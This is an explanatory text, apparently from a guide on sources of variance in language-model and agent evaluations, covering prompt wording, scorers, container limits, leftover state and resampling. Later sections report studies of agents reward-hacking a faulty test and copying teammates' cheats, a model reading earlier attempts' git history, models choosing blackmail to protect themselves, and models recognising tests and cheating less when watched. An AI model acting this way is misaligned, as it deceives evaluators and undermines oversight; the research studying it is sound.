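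The order of worked examples in the prompt can also change the score. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Qwen3 8B scored between 35.8% and 69.8% on 1,000 MMLU questions when only the order of the same five examples changed. The study tried five orders of one set of examples on one model, so it doesn't establish how large the effect usually is.

### Reasoning length and output format

Prompt wording can also change how much a model reasons before it answers. *Composition Collapse* (2026) tested Qwen2.5 7B on 122 questions that required combining facts. Removing an instruction to reason for one to four sentences before answering changed the final answer on most of the questions.

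The required output format can interfere with a model's reasoning. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) compared equally detailed instructions to answer in prose and in JSON on hard mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 80.7% in prose and 52.5% in JSON, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in both. The paper attributes Haiku's loss to having to reason and produce the structure at the same time. If the answers themselves are wrong, a more lenient scorer would not recover that loss.

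Longer reasoning may also exceed the limit on answer length. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Qwen3 8B got 51.6% of grade-school mathematics problems right with a limit of 256 tokens, which cut off 59% of its answers. With 512 tokens, it got 92.0% right and only 3% of its answers were cut off. At the lower limit, a wording that encourages longer explanations could lower the score substantially even if the model reasoned just as well. Evaluators could detect this by saving the length of each answer and the reason it ended.

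### Ambiguous questions and missing context

Sometimes two wordings get different answers because the question leaves out something the model needs. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026) tested this by giving GPT-4o-mini all, part or none of the passage each question was about. The model answered 400 questions from SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short passages, ten times each at temperature 0.7.

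His approach comes from *multiple imputation*, in which statisticians fill each gap in a dataset several times with different plausible values. The spread between the completed datasets then shows how much uncertainty the gaps cause. Similarly, if a model has to guess missing context, its guesses should vary. van Buuren measures the spread by the entropy of the answers,

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

where p_k is the share of answers that are the same as answer k. Entropy is zero if all the answers agree. If one answer makes up 40% of the draws and three others 20% each, it is 1.33.

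He describes three cases, all for questions that the model answered correctly with the full passage:

| Case | Answers without the passage | Example | Share of the 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | Always right | Which team represented the AFC at Super Bowl 50? | 13.5% |
| Biased | Always the same wrong answer | What does AFC stand for? | 10.2% |
| Uncertain | Varied | What was the theme of Super Bowl 50? | 43.8% |

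The remaining 32.5% fit none of these patterns. In the biased example, the passage was about American football, so the right answer was "American Football Conference". Without the passage, the model kept answering "Asian Football Confederation", which is a good answer to a different reading of the question. Repeated runs showed a constant bias and no variance, because every run lacked the same information and the model filled the gap the same way each time. The model's answers did not vary without the passage on the 95 questions in the memorised and biased groups, and it got 41 of them wrong.

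The score may not vary even in the uncertain case. Without the passage, the model gave several different themes for Super Bowl 50, but all were wrong, so its pass rate was zero every time. An evaluator has to compare the answers themselves to see how much they differ. With the prompt held fixed, this variation counts as chance variance, although supplying the passage would remove most of it.

van Buuren calls the share of the entropy that context removes the *resolution ratio*. It was about 0.8 on average with the full passage. An evaluator could use it on a suspicious question by adding a clarification and checking whether the answers converge. The ratio is zero by definition if the answers did not vary to begin with, so it misses the biased cases. Changing the wording can catch them. If one prompt asks what AFC stands for and another asks what it stands for in American football, the change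 in the answer reveals the missing context.

Benchmarks contain such ambiguities by accident. Berriche and colleagues audited one whose general instructions told the model to "select the correct answers", while the wording of some questions suggested that only one was correct. The eight models with readable answers chose a single option on 10% to 33% of the 927 questions that had several correct options, and the scorer gave those answers no credit.

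Opinion questions may have no intended answer to recover. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), a study of personality and attitude tests for models, agrees with Hua and colleagues that part of the measured sensitivity comes from how researchers read the answers. But it points out that the prompt in these tests also defines the persona answering, so changing the wording may change the respondent too.

### Rescoring stored outputs

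Berriche and colleagues distinguish *re-scoring*, which applies a new rule to stored outputs, from *re-generation*, which queries the model again. It is better to start with re-scoring because it takes little effort and changes only the scorer. The evaluator can then compare the answers across wordings, and finally check whether the wordings mean the same thing.

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 200 multiple-choice questions, each asked in four wordings. The original scorer accepts an answer only if it begins with an option letter. A second scorer reads the whole answer and finds the option the model chose. The evaluator also runs the first wording twice to see how many answers change by chance.

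| Wording | Original scorer | Second scorer | Answers that differ from the first run of wording 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Give the letter of the correct option | 78.0% | 78.5% | 12 in a second run |
| 2. Choose the best option | 76.0% | 79.0% | 13 |
| 3. Which option is right, and why? | 52.0% | 77.5% | 14 |
| 4. Select the correct answers | 70.0% | 72.5% | 31 |

Rescoring reduces the standard deviation between wordings from 11.8 to 3.0 points, which removes 94% of the variance. Most of that variance came from wording 3, where the model explained its choice before naming it.

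The last column shows that wordings 2 and 3 change about as many answers as a second run of wording 1 does. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, makes the same comparison. The flaws its system extracted from reviews under paraphrased prompts had an overlap of 0.75 with the original ones, compared with 0.68 between two runs of the original prompts. Without the second run, an evaluator might have attributed ordinary variation between runs to the paraphrase.

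Wording 4 changes many more answers, 31 in all. The evaluator reads them and finds that the model often chose two options, because the plural "answers" in the prompt had turned a single-choice question into a different task. Without wording 4, the standard deviation of the scores is 0.8 points. Chance alone would produce about √(12/2)/200, or 1.2 points, if all 12 changes between the two runs of wording 1 altered whether the answer was right. The three remaining scores therefore show no sign of a further cause.

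The second scorer can introduce new errors. One that marked every answer correct would remove all the variance, so a smaller spread doesn't prove that a scorer is better. The evaluator should check a sample of the second scorer's decisions by hand, especially where the two scorers disagree, and should count unreadable answers instead of dropping them. Berriche and colleagues found a model with only two readable answers out of 1,000. Both were right, so the benchmark's rule gave the model 100%.

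If the second scorer is a language model, its prompt can also affect the scores. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judging prompts with more similar meanings did not produce more consistent verdicts (the correlation was −0.11). Hua and colleagues got nearly identical results from two different judges, but those judges only had to compare short answers with a reference. Deciding whether an answer is safe is harder, and the judges in Messing's study often disagreed about it.

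## Checking the environment in which agents run

An *agent* is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line. The scaffold runs each command the model issues and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next command. When a model only answers questions, the state is mainly in the prompt, the serving system and the scorer. An agent's results also depend on the machine where its commands run, including the available memory, processor time and working time, network access, installed software packages, and anything left there by earlier attempts or other agents. Any of these can differ between two attempts that begin with the same prompt.

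### Memory limits

Evaluators usually give each attempt its own *container*, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 technical tasks that agents carry out on a command line, lists a recommended amount of memory and processor time for each task. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports that when the company ran the benchmark on its own cluster, its scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of errors mostly unrelated to the model.

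The discrepancy came from how the cluster enforced the recommendations. Container software has one setting for the memory it guarantees a container and another for the limit above which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use was enough to end an attempt. The leaderboard's provider allowed containers to exceed the recommended amount temporarily.

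Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks at six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. These are the results for three of them:

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| As recommended, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommendation | 2.1% | About 2 points higher (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

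Up to three times the recommendation, extra resources mainly prevented spurious crashes. The score changed little because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, errors fell by another 1.6 points but the score rose by almost 4. Even if every attempt saved from a crash had succeeded, that would explain only 1.6 points of the rise. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that work only with plenty of memory. A generous limit thus changes what the test measures. On one statistics task, for example, some models first install a large set of Python packages. With a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they write any code, while models that program the mathematics from scratch can still succeed.

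Anthropic recommends specifying the guaranteed and maximum resources separately, and choosing them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. It considers three times the recommended amount a reasonable maximum for Terminal-Bench 2.0. But a 2-point rise in score with p = 0.40 implies a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a true effect of 5 points would also fit the data.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, giving agents five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic doesn't give a p-value. If results on these problems vary by chance about as much as they did for the two agents in the earlier baseline calculation, the standard error of the difference is between 0.7 and 0.9 points. The gain would then be about two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

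A fixed memory limit causes a constant bias, and Anthropic noticed this one only because another organisation's scores differed from its own. Memory can also become missing state, for example when containers share a machine and each one's available memory depends on what the others are doing.

### Time limits and Terminal-Bench 4.0

A slow server can make an agent fail a task by pushing it past the time limit. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls to a model, each taking 5 seconds, and its commands take another 300 seconds. It finishes in 800 seconds, within a limit of 900. If the server is busy and each call takes 7 seconds, the same work takes 1,000 seconds and the attempt fails.

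Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day and suspects that changes in response time are the reason. It hasn't measured the effect, but it recommends running evaluations at several times and on several days.

Time limits can also distort comparisons between scaffolds. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of failed attempts on a revised version of Terminal-Bench had run out of time. With the usual limit, scores in two scaffolds differed by 20 points for GPT-5.4 and 30 points for GPT-5.4 mini. A longer limit closed the gap for GPT-5.4 and reduced it to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini, so most of the apparent difference in ability was due to speed.

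The Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0, released in 2026. They ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Every task now allows eight hours, and leading models rarely or never run out of time. Version 4.0 produces fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0, though the team doesn't give the numbers. Most of the remaining errors are refusals or answers that exceed the output token limit, which more memory or time would not prevent.

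The new limits may not explain the whole improvement, because the team also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. But Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), an account by one of the benchmark's contributors, says some tasks in version 3.0 had failed because their budget was too small.

### Packages, network access and tests

Evaluators can keep the software in a container the same by starting every run from the same saved image, but what the agent downloads while it works can still change. Terminal-Bench 2.0 used saved images, but packages, websites and other outside resources changed after its release. Terminal-Bench (2026) counts nine tasks with this problem, while Buchanan and colleagues, who allow a task to have several faults, count twelve. Correcting these and other faults raised one agent's score by more than 10 points, although the ranking of 19 agents stayed much the same (a rank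 correlation of 0.958).

A simple way to check the environment is to run the benchmark's own reference solution, which involves no model. If a solution that used to pass now fails, the environment or the tests have changed. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes converting many benchmarks to a common format and reports that in several of them the published solution failed the tests, usually because the environment had changed since release.

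A passing reference solution doesn't guarantee that other correct solutions will pass. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) graded solutions without network access, with only the packages that the reference solution needed. The reference solution passed on all 11 tasks, but six of 15 other accepted solutions failed. All six passed once they had the packages they needed. The researchers deliberately chose tasks where this was likely, so the figures don't show how common the problem is.

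Ding and colleagues tested how stable the grading itself is by rerunning the tests on the saved code from 1,929 archived evaluations of coding agents. They ran the tests for each evaluation three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one processor. Only two evaluations gave inconsistent results with four processors, and only those two had a different majority result with a quarter of a processor.

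In another 23 evaluations, all six new runs agreed with one another but not with the archived result. Nine were for tasks whose tests needed a web address that the new containers could not reach. Seven followed a change in the list of required tests. The other seven disagreements had no known cause and disappeared when the researchers repeated the evaluations on a second machine. Repeating these 23 evaluations in one environment would have shown no variance.

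Grading is less stable when the score depends on speed. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which asks agents to make programs faster, judged the same finished programs repeatedly. Noise in the judging accounted for about a third of the variance between GPT-6 Astra's runs, but with only three runs that estimate is very uncertain. Ten programs also switched between being judged correct and incorrect. For seven of them, a numerical result was within the permitted error one time and outside it the other.

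### Leftover files

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting every attempt in a clean environment. Leftover files, cached data or exhausted memory can make several attempts fail together, so they are no longer independent. Leftover data can also raise scores. In some internal evaluations, Claude gained an advantage by reading the git history (a record of changes to the code) from earlier attempts.

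A small leak of state between attempts can have a large effect on results. Suppose an agent solves a task 30% of the time in a clean container. If the container keeps the first successful solution and every later attempt copies it, the agent will pass 7.7 of ten attempts on average. The results would show a distinctive pattern of a few failures followed only by passes. To look for weaker effects, the evaluator can compare early attempts with late ones, or reused containers with fresh ones.

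The answer may also be in the task's files from the start. *DistDebug-Bench*, which asks agents to find the causes of bugs in distributed systems, originally included code changes made after each bug, including the fixes. According to *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), an automatic check flagged 28.3% of GPT-5.4's attempts for traces of the original bug report's number. After the researchers removed the later changes, it flagged 1.1%. The check would miss an agent that found the fix without using that number.

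*MOSAIC-Bench* (2026), a security benchmark that reuses containers to save time, compared eight attempts running in parallel with attempts running one after another. All 156 pairs of verdicts matched, so a disagreement rate above about 2% is unlikely. This is good evidence that parallel attempts did not interfere with each other. However, if the sequential attempts also shared a container, files left by earlier attempts could have affected both sets. Evaluators can test for both problems by running tasks back to back as well as in parallel. Snorkel AI reports that doing so exposed failures that a single clean run would have missed.

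### Where 60,000 attempts diverged

Agents can get very different results even when the environment starts in the same state. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reset the software to the same state before each run, but one model's score on one task still ranged from 0 to 0.679. The reset makes leftover data an unlikely cause, but chance or a slow server could still explain the variation.

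Bjarnason and colleagues examined their 60,000 attempts at SWE-Bench-Verified to find where such differences begin. Chance can explain the variation between runs for two of their agents, as the earlier baseline calculation showed. The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, which is also about what we should expect from standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points, because ten normally distributed scores span about 3.1 standard deviations on average.

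In the simpler of the two scaffolds, two attempts by DeepSWE-preview at the same task first differed at a median of token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0. At that point an agent is usually still writing its first message and hasn't run a command, so the container can't have caused the difference. Sampling is enough to explain it at the higher temperatures, and rounding in the serving system is the likely cause at temperature 0. Small differences in wording can lead to different commands and opposite results.

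Evaluators can use the same comparison on their own logs. If two attempts first differ in the model's text, the cause is probably sampling or the server. If the model issued identical commands and got different outputs, something in the environment differed, though the difference may be as trivial as a timestamp. The comparison is less useful after the first difference, because the attempts then usually issue different commands. An evaluator can check the environment further by replaying the commands from one attempt in several fresh containers.

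### Other agents

When agents work together, each one's behaviour can depend on what the others have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test expected the wrong answer, and the instructions forbade writing code specially to pass that test. When working alone, 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated.

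Agents working in teams could open a file that showed their teammates' earlier submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted them. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated, and 64 always submitted honest code. Among the rest, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those with none. If f is the share of agents with a cheating neighbour, the average cheating rate is

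average = 0.44f + 0.02(1 − f)

| Share with a cheating neighbour | Average cheating rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4% |
| 20% | 10% |
| 67% | 30% |

An average cheating rate of 10% could mean that every agent has a one in ten chance of cheating, or that a fifth of them cheat almost half the time and the rest hardly ever. The average can also triple without any change in the model. On one problem, in networks where the honest agents posted no warnings, the rate rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. If the cheating rates for agents with and without a cheating neighbour stayed the same, the share of agents with such a neighbour must have risen from about 21% to 67%. To detect this shift, an evaluator needs to know what each agent saw and when.

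The network comparison alone can't show that neighbours cause cheating, because agents near a cheater may also have had a problem that was easier to cheat on. None of the 3,055 agents working on a second problem cheated. Vaid got stronger evidence from experiments that changed only the shared file. When one accepted cheat was added, GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 attempts where it could see an accepted cheat.

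One sentence in the instructions also made a large difference. When the instructions said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 single agents cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty file cheated.

### What to log

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording an agent's inputs, every step it takes, and its outputs, including how the grader reached its decision. The paper notes that an agent's instructions may come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider, so it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what input the agent received.

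A minor irregularity can reveal a serious fault. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes an evaluation in which gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, solved only 42% of software problems, although OpenAI had reported 62%. The researchers noticed that the server sometimes reused none of the earlier conversation, when it should have reused nearly all of it. They found that the serving software was garbling some of the model's commands. The model then received an error message, treated the error as its own and sometimes gave up on a useful step. After the researchers made the software retry garbled commands, the score rose to 64.64%.

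For each attempt, an evaluator should log at least the following:

| What to log | Failures it can reveal |
|---|---|
| All text the model received, including system prompt and tool descriptions | Changed, missing or conflicting instructions |
| Versions of the benchmark, scaffold, container image and packages | Tasks that broke because software changed |
| Guaranteed and maximum memory, peak use, processor share and host machine | Crashes from memory spikes, or attempts that failed together on an overloaded machine |
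| Start time, time limit and duration of every model call and command | Timeouts caused by slow servers, and differences between times of day |
| Network requests and their errors | Failed downloads, or solutions copied from the internet |
| Files and git history at the start, and earlier attempts in the same container | Answers or damage left by earlier attempts |
| Every command with its raw output, and the number of reused tokens | Garbled commands, missing tools, or outputs that differ after identical commands |
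| Messages and shared files the agent read, with their contents at that moment | Cheating or mistakes copied from other agents |
| Reason the attempt ended | Refusals, crashes and exceeded limits that the scorer counted as wrong answers |
| Final files, version of the tests and full test output | Unstable tests, changed tests, or correct work that the grader rejected |

Saving the final files also lets the evaluator apply corrected tests without running the agent again. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has copied these files to a separate container for grading, partly for this reason.

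A log can show that a container crashed but not whether the agent would have succeeded without the crash. Suppose 6% of attempts crash, the rest have a 60% pass rate, and the crashed ones would have passed 20% of the time. Counting crashes as failures gives a score of 56.4%, and leaving them out gives 60%, but without crashes the score would have been 57.6%. The evaluator can better estimate that figure by rerunning the crashed attempts with enough memory to prevent the crash but not so much that new approaches become possible.

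## Checking what happens early in the model's own output

The pairs of attempts that Bjarnason and colleagues compared usually diverged before the agent had run a command. From then on, the model was continuing a different text in each attempt. An evaluator can measure how much the final result depends on that early text.

### What a model carries from one call to the next

A standard language model keeps nothing between separate calls. A chat program that seems to remember an earlier message is sending the conversation again with each new one. Jahrens and Martinetz (2025), in *Why LLMs Cannot Think and How to Fix It*, write the model's internal state as

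State_t = f(X_1, ..., X_t)

where X_1 to X_t are the tokens so far, including the model's own. Apart from rounding differences on the server, the only randomness is in drawing the next token.

Their example is a game of rock, paper, scissors. The user asks the model to choose silently, and the model replies that it has chosen. The choice isn't in the text, so it can't differ between two identical copies of the conversation. When the user asks what the model chose, it either picks an option at that moment or names a favourite that it would name in every copy.

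Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models with a similar game. *Latent state persistence* means keeping a value over several exchanges without writing it down. They asked each model to think of an integer from 1 to 10, followed this with an acknowledgement that it had done so, and then asked a single question, such as whether the number was 4. They asked each of the ten possible questions 200 times in separate conversations. If a model settles on a number before the question and answers honestly, then

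Σ_i P(yes | "Is it i?") = 1

The sum was below 0.05 for 11 of the 17 models, because they almost always answered no. It was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.195 for Llama 3.1 405B.

A sum near 1 doesn't show that a model has settled on a number. With ten numbers, a model that answered yes at random one time in ten would also have a sum of 1. One version of GPT-4o had a sum of 1.085 with ten numbers, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty. A low sum doesn't show whether a model has no number or has one and denies it.

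In another game, GPT-4o claimed to have picked an object and answered up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. In 173 of 200 games, its answers eventually ruled out every object on the list. The lack of a hidden choice can explain only a small part of these failures, though Huang and colleagues blame it for them. When they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 145 of 200 games.

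Writing the state down made a larger difference in a third experiment, in which models had to keep track of four unspoken numbers through the steps of a magic trick. Models that answered without written reasoning succeeded at most 26% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in text first, succeeded in all 150 trials.

If a model's answers to identical requests get worse for an afternoon, the cause must be in the text it received or the system that ran it. Within a run, though, each token the model samples becomes part of the text, so a chance draw at token 5 is still part of the state at token 500.

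### Splitting the variance at one point in a run

To find out how much the early text matters, an evaluator can stop runs partway and resample the rest:

1. Run the model several times on the same prompt and cut each output at the same point, such as after 200 tokens.
2. Have the model continue each of these *prefixes* many times with new random draws.
3. For each prefix, compute q, the share of continuations that end in the outcome of interest, such as a refusal.

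If Y is 1 when the outcome occurs and 0 otherwise, the law of total variance gives

Var(Y) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]

Var(q) is the variance that the prefix explains, and E[q(1 − q)] is the variance that remains. The explained share is zero before the model has written anything and reaches 100% by the end of the run. Repeating the procedure at several cut points shows where in the run the outcome is decided.

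The estimates need the same small-sample correction as the chance baseline, applied to prefixes instead of items. With ten continuations per prefix and no correction, the prefix would appear to explain 10% of the variance even if it had no effect. When testing an agent, the evaluator also has to restore the files and running programs to their state at the end of the prefix.

### Where the outcome is decided

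In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues resampled from every token of an answer. They used GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. At each position they tried every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, up to ten, and drew 30 continuations from each. This took about a million tokens per question. They then used a statistical model to look for change points, where the distribution of final answers shifted abruptly.

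In one question, the model had to identify an actress from her date of birth. The correct one, Robin Tunney, was the most likely answer until token 34, where the model wrote "Mia" and nearly all the probability moved to Mia Sara. In a math problem, the answer depended on whether the model opened a bracket or wrote "by".

Bigelow and colleagues found at least one such turning point in 63% of answers to a puzzle about the last letters of names, 43% of answers to MMLU questions, and none of the answers to a simple puzzle about coin flips.

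They also estimate that, depending on the task, an answer has on average only a 13% to 33% chance of reaching its end without drawing a token that would greatly change the likely outcome. That range may be too low, because they weighted each continuation by its probability even though the model had already drawn likely continuations more often. A few of the 30 continuations could therefore dominate the estimate and make it noisier, and noise can be mistaken for a real change in the likely outcome.

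In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled from each sentence instead. They chose ten hard mathematics problems that a small DeepSeek reasoning model got right 25% to 75% of the time, and took one right and one wrong solution to each. They drew 100 continuations at each sentence, then compared the final answers when the model wrote that sentence with the final answers when it wrote one with a different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the largest effects. Calculations mattered less, probably because the plan had already determined most of them.

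Interrupting the model and making it answer at once gave a different result, in which calculations mattered most. This method shows what the model would answer at that point in the run. An evaluator who wants to explain differences between finished runs needs resampling, which shows where a run is likely to end.

The choice of method also affects claims that models decide early. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) interrupted three models after every sentence of their reasoning. It defines the commitment boundary as the sentence that most increases the model's confidence in its answer. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. But the paper located the boundary using the whole run, and excluded runs in which reasoning added little confidence.

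*VERS* (2026) describes a test that stops a model as soon as it has given the same answer at four interruptions in a row, without looking ahead at later output. That answer was right 39.5% of the time, 13.7 percentage points less often than when the model kept reasoning, so many answers that looked settled could still change.

Uncertainty about the next token is also a poor guide to where the chance of success changes. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) samples 16 continuations from each of 128 points in one long mathematics solution. The estimated chance of a right answer varied between 62% and 100% in the first quarter of the text and later stayed at 100%. Yet six of the ten points chosen for high token uncertainty were in the part where the estimate stayed at 100%, and the options there differed only in wording.

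The opening words of a model's output can affect its performance by setting the style of reasoning. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that small changes to the first tokens could switch a model between working straight through a problem and repeatedly going back over its steps, with large differences in performance.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) applied resampling to refusals. They sampled eight reasoning texts per prompt from each of four open-weight models, cut each text at several points, and drew eight responses from each prefix. They report the open variance as the average of 4q(1 − q), where q is the probability of refusal. This measure is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. The average was already below 0.2 after the first 20% of the reasoning.

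This doesn't show that the first 20% determined the outcome, because the prompt may have already done so. A prompt that the model refuses in 95% of runs has a value of 0.19 before the model writes anything. Ri and colleagues could predict refusals well from the model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning. Given one refused and one answered prompt, their classifier ranked the refused one higher 84% to 95% of the time. To measure what the early reasoning adds, an evaluator has to compare the open variance with the total variance between runs of the same prompt.

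### A refusal that follows an early remark

Suppose a model refuses a certain request in 30% of runs. In a quarter of the runs, the model begins its reasoning by calling the request a test, and it refuses in 90% of those runs. It refuses in 10% of the other runs.

| Start of the reasoning | Share of runs | Refusal rate | Variance among these runs | Squared distance from overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
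| Calls the request a test | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Anything else | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Weighted average | | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

The total variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the early remark accounts for 0.12 of it, or 57%.

This shows where the randomness enters but doesn't remove it. The model drew the remark at random, so if the prompt, server and settings stay the same, the full variance of 0.21 is still due to chance, and the next run still has a 30% chance of ending in a refusal. But ten continuations of one prefix that contains the remark would produce about nine refusals. An evaluator who treated them as ten independent runs would greatly overestimate the refusal rate.

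As with the agents that had cheating neighbours, the overall refusal rate can also change because the mix of openings changes. If a hidden instruction in the system prompt doubled the share of runs that begin with the remark, refusals would rise from 30% to 50%, even if the refusal rate after each kind of opening stayed the same.

The remark may not cause the refusals, since earlier words in the reasoning, or hidden text in the prompt, could lead to both. To check, the evaluator can resample the next sentence many times from the point just before the remark, let the model continue, and compare the refusal rates with and without the remark. If the model refuses about 90% of the time either way, the earlier text had already made refusal likely. If the rates are still 90% and 10%, the difference arises from that sentence onward, though other words in the sentence could be responsible.

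In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found a case where the stated reason was probably a symptom. They studied four models in an invented scenario where the model could blackmail someone, apparently to protect itself. For each model, they took 20 runs that ended in blackmail and drew 100 continuations at each sentence. In some sentences, the model declared that its survival came first, which looks like a motive. Removing these sentences hardly changed the final decision. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had more effect.

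An idea that an evaluator removes may come back a few sentences later, so Macar and colleagues kept resampling until it stayed out of the rest of the text. This took only about one to four attempts for statements about survival, fewer than for any other kind of sentence.

They also inserted sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced itself at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. So even if an evaluator pastes "this is a test" into the reasoning and sees no change, a similar remark could still have an effect when the model produces it itself.

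Sometimes the influence of early output builds up over several sentences. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that favoured a wrong answer. They picked runs where the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint, copied the beginning of the reasoning into a prompt without the hint, and resampled the rest. The more reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a jump at any one sentence, so a search for a single decisive sentence would have missed the influence.

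### How often models recognise tests

Most evaluations do not record whether the model recognizes that it is being tested. In 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had recognized them as tests. The model often remarked that it was being tested, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes from the *system card*, the developer's report on the model's tests and safety.

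Usually, another model searches the reasoning for such remarks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two sets of results. For one, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had the model write a new last turn with simulated tools. This method resamples from a point but uses a single continuation per model, so it gives average rates and can't separate settled from open variance. The other set comes from Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model for deception and sabotage.

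Anthropic also looks for recognition in the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator model with interpretability tools examined each test transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means recognition appeared to shape a concrete choice.

| Model | Test | Evidence of recognition | Share |
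|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work | Remarks in reasoning | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work | Remarks in reasoning | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo, very high effort | Remarks in reasoning | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo, very high effort | Remarks in reasoning | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo, maximum effort | Remarks in reasoning | 50.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's behavioural audit | Internal activity linked to a choice | 35% |
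| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's behavioural audit | Internal activity linked to a choice | 43% |

How often a model remarks that it is being tested depends heavily on the test as well as the model. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that such remarks were extremely rare in its tests, but describes it as likely that models sometimes recognise a test without saying so.

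*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) shows that a model's internal recognition of a test can cause it to remark on being tested. The researchers changed the internal activity of several small models to resemble their activity during a test, and the models then remarked more often on being tested. For Qwen3-8B, the average score on a scale from 0 to 3 rose by as much as 1.5. The remark is therefore at least partly an effect of recognition, and an evaluator who counts only remarks will miss runs where the model recognized the test without mentioning it.

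### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Measuring how often models recognise tests doesn't show how much this changes their behaviour. This is cheema's complaint about Mythos 5.2. The 43% figure refers to transcripts where recognition seemed to affect a choice, but Anthropic gives little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, released earlier in 2026, voiced recognition much more than earlier models did, but with "only modest behavioral effects".

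In the simulated coding work, GPT-6 Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI partly checked whether this was because the models recognised they were being tested. Among tasks where neither model remarked on being tested, Astra received about 57% fewer flags. Test recognition that the models voiced therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although silent recognition still could.

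Changing what the model is told gives more direct evidence. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that offered an opportunity to cheat and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

The author calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single environment. The line may also have worked as an instruction by implying that someone cared how the agent behaved. Testing a line which states that an unrelated property is being measured would help separate the effect of such an implied instruction from the effect of recognising a test.

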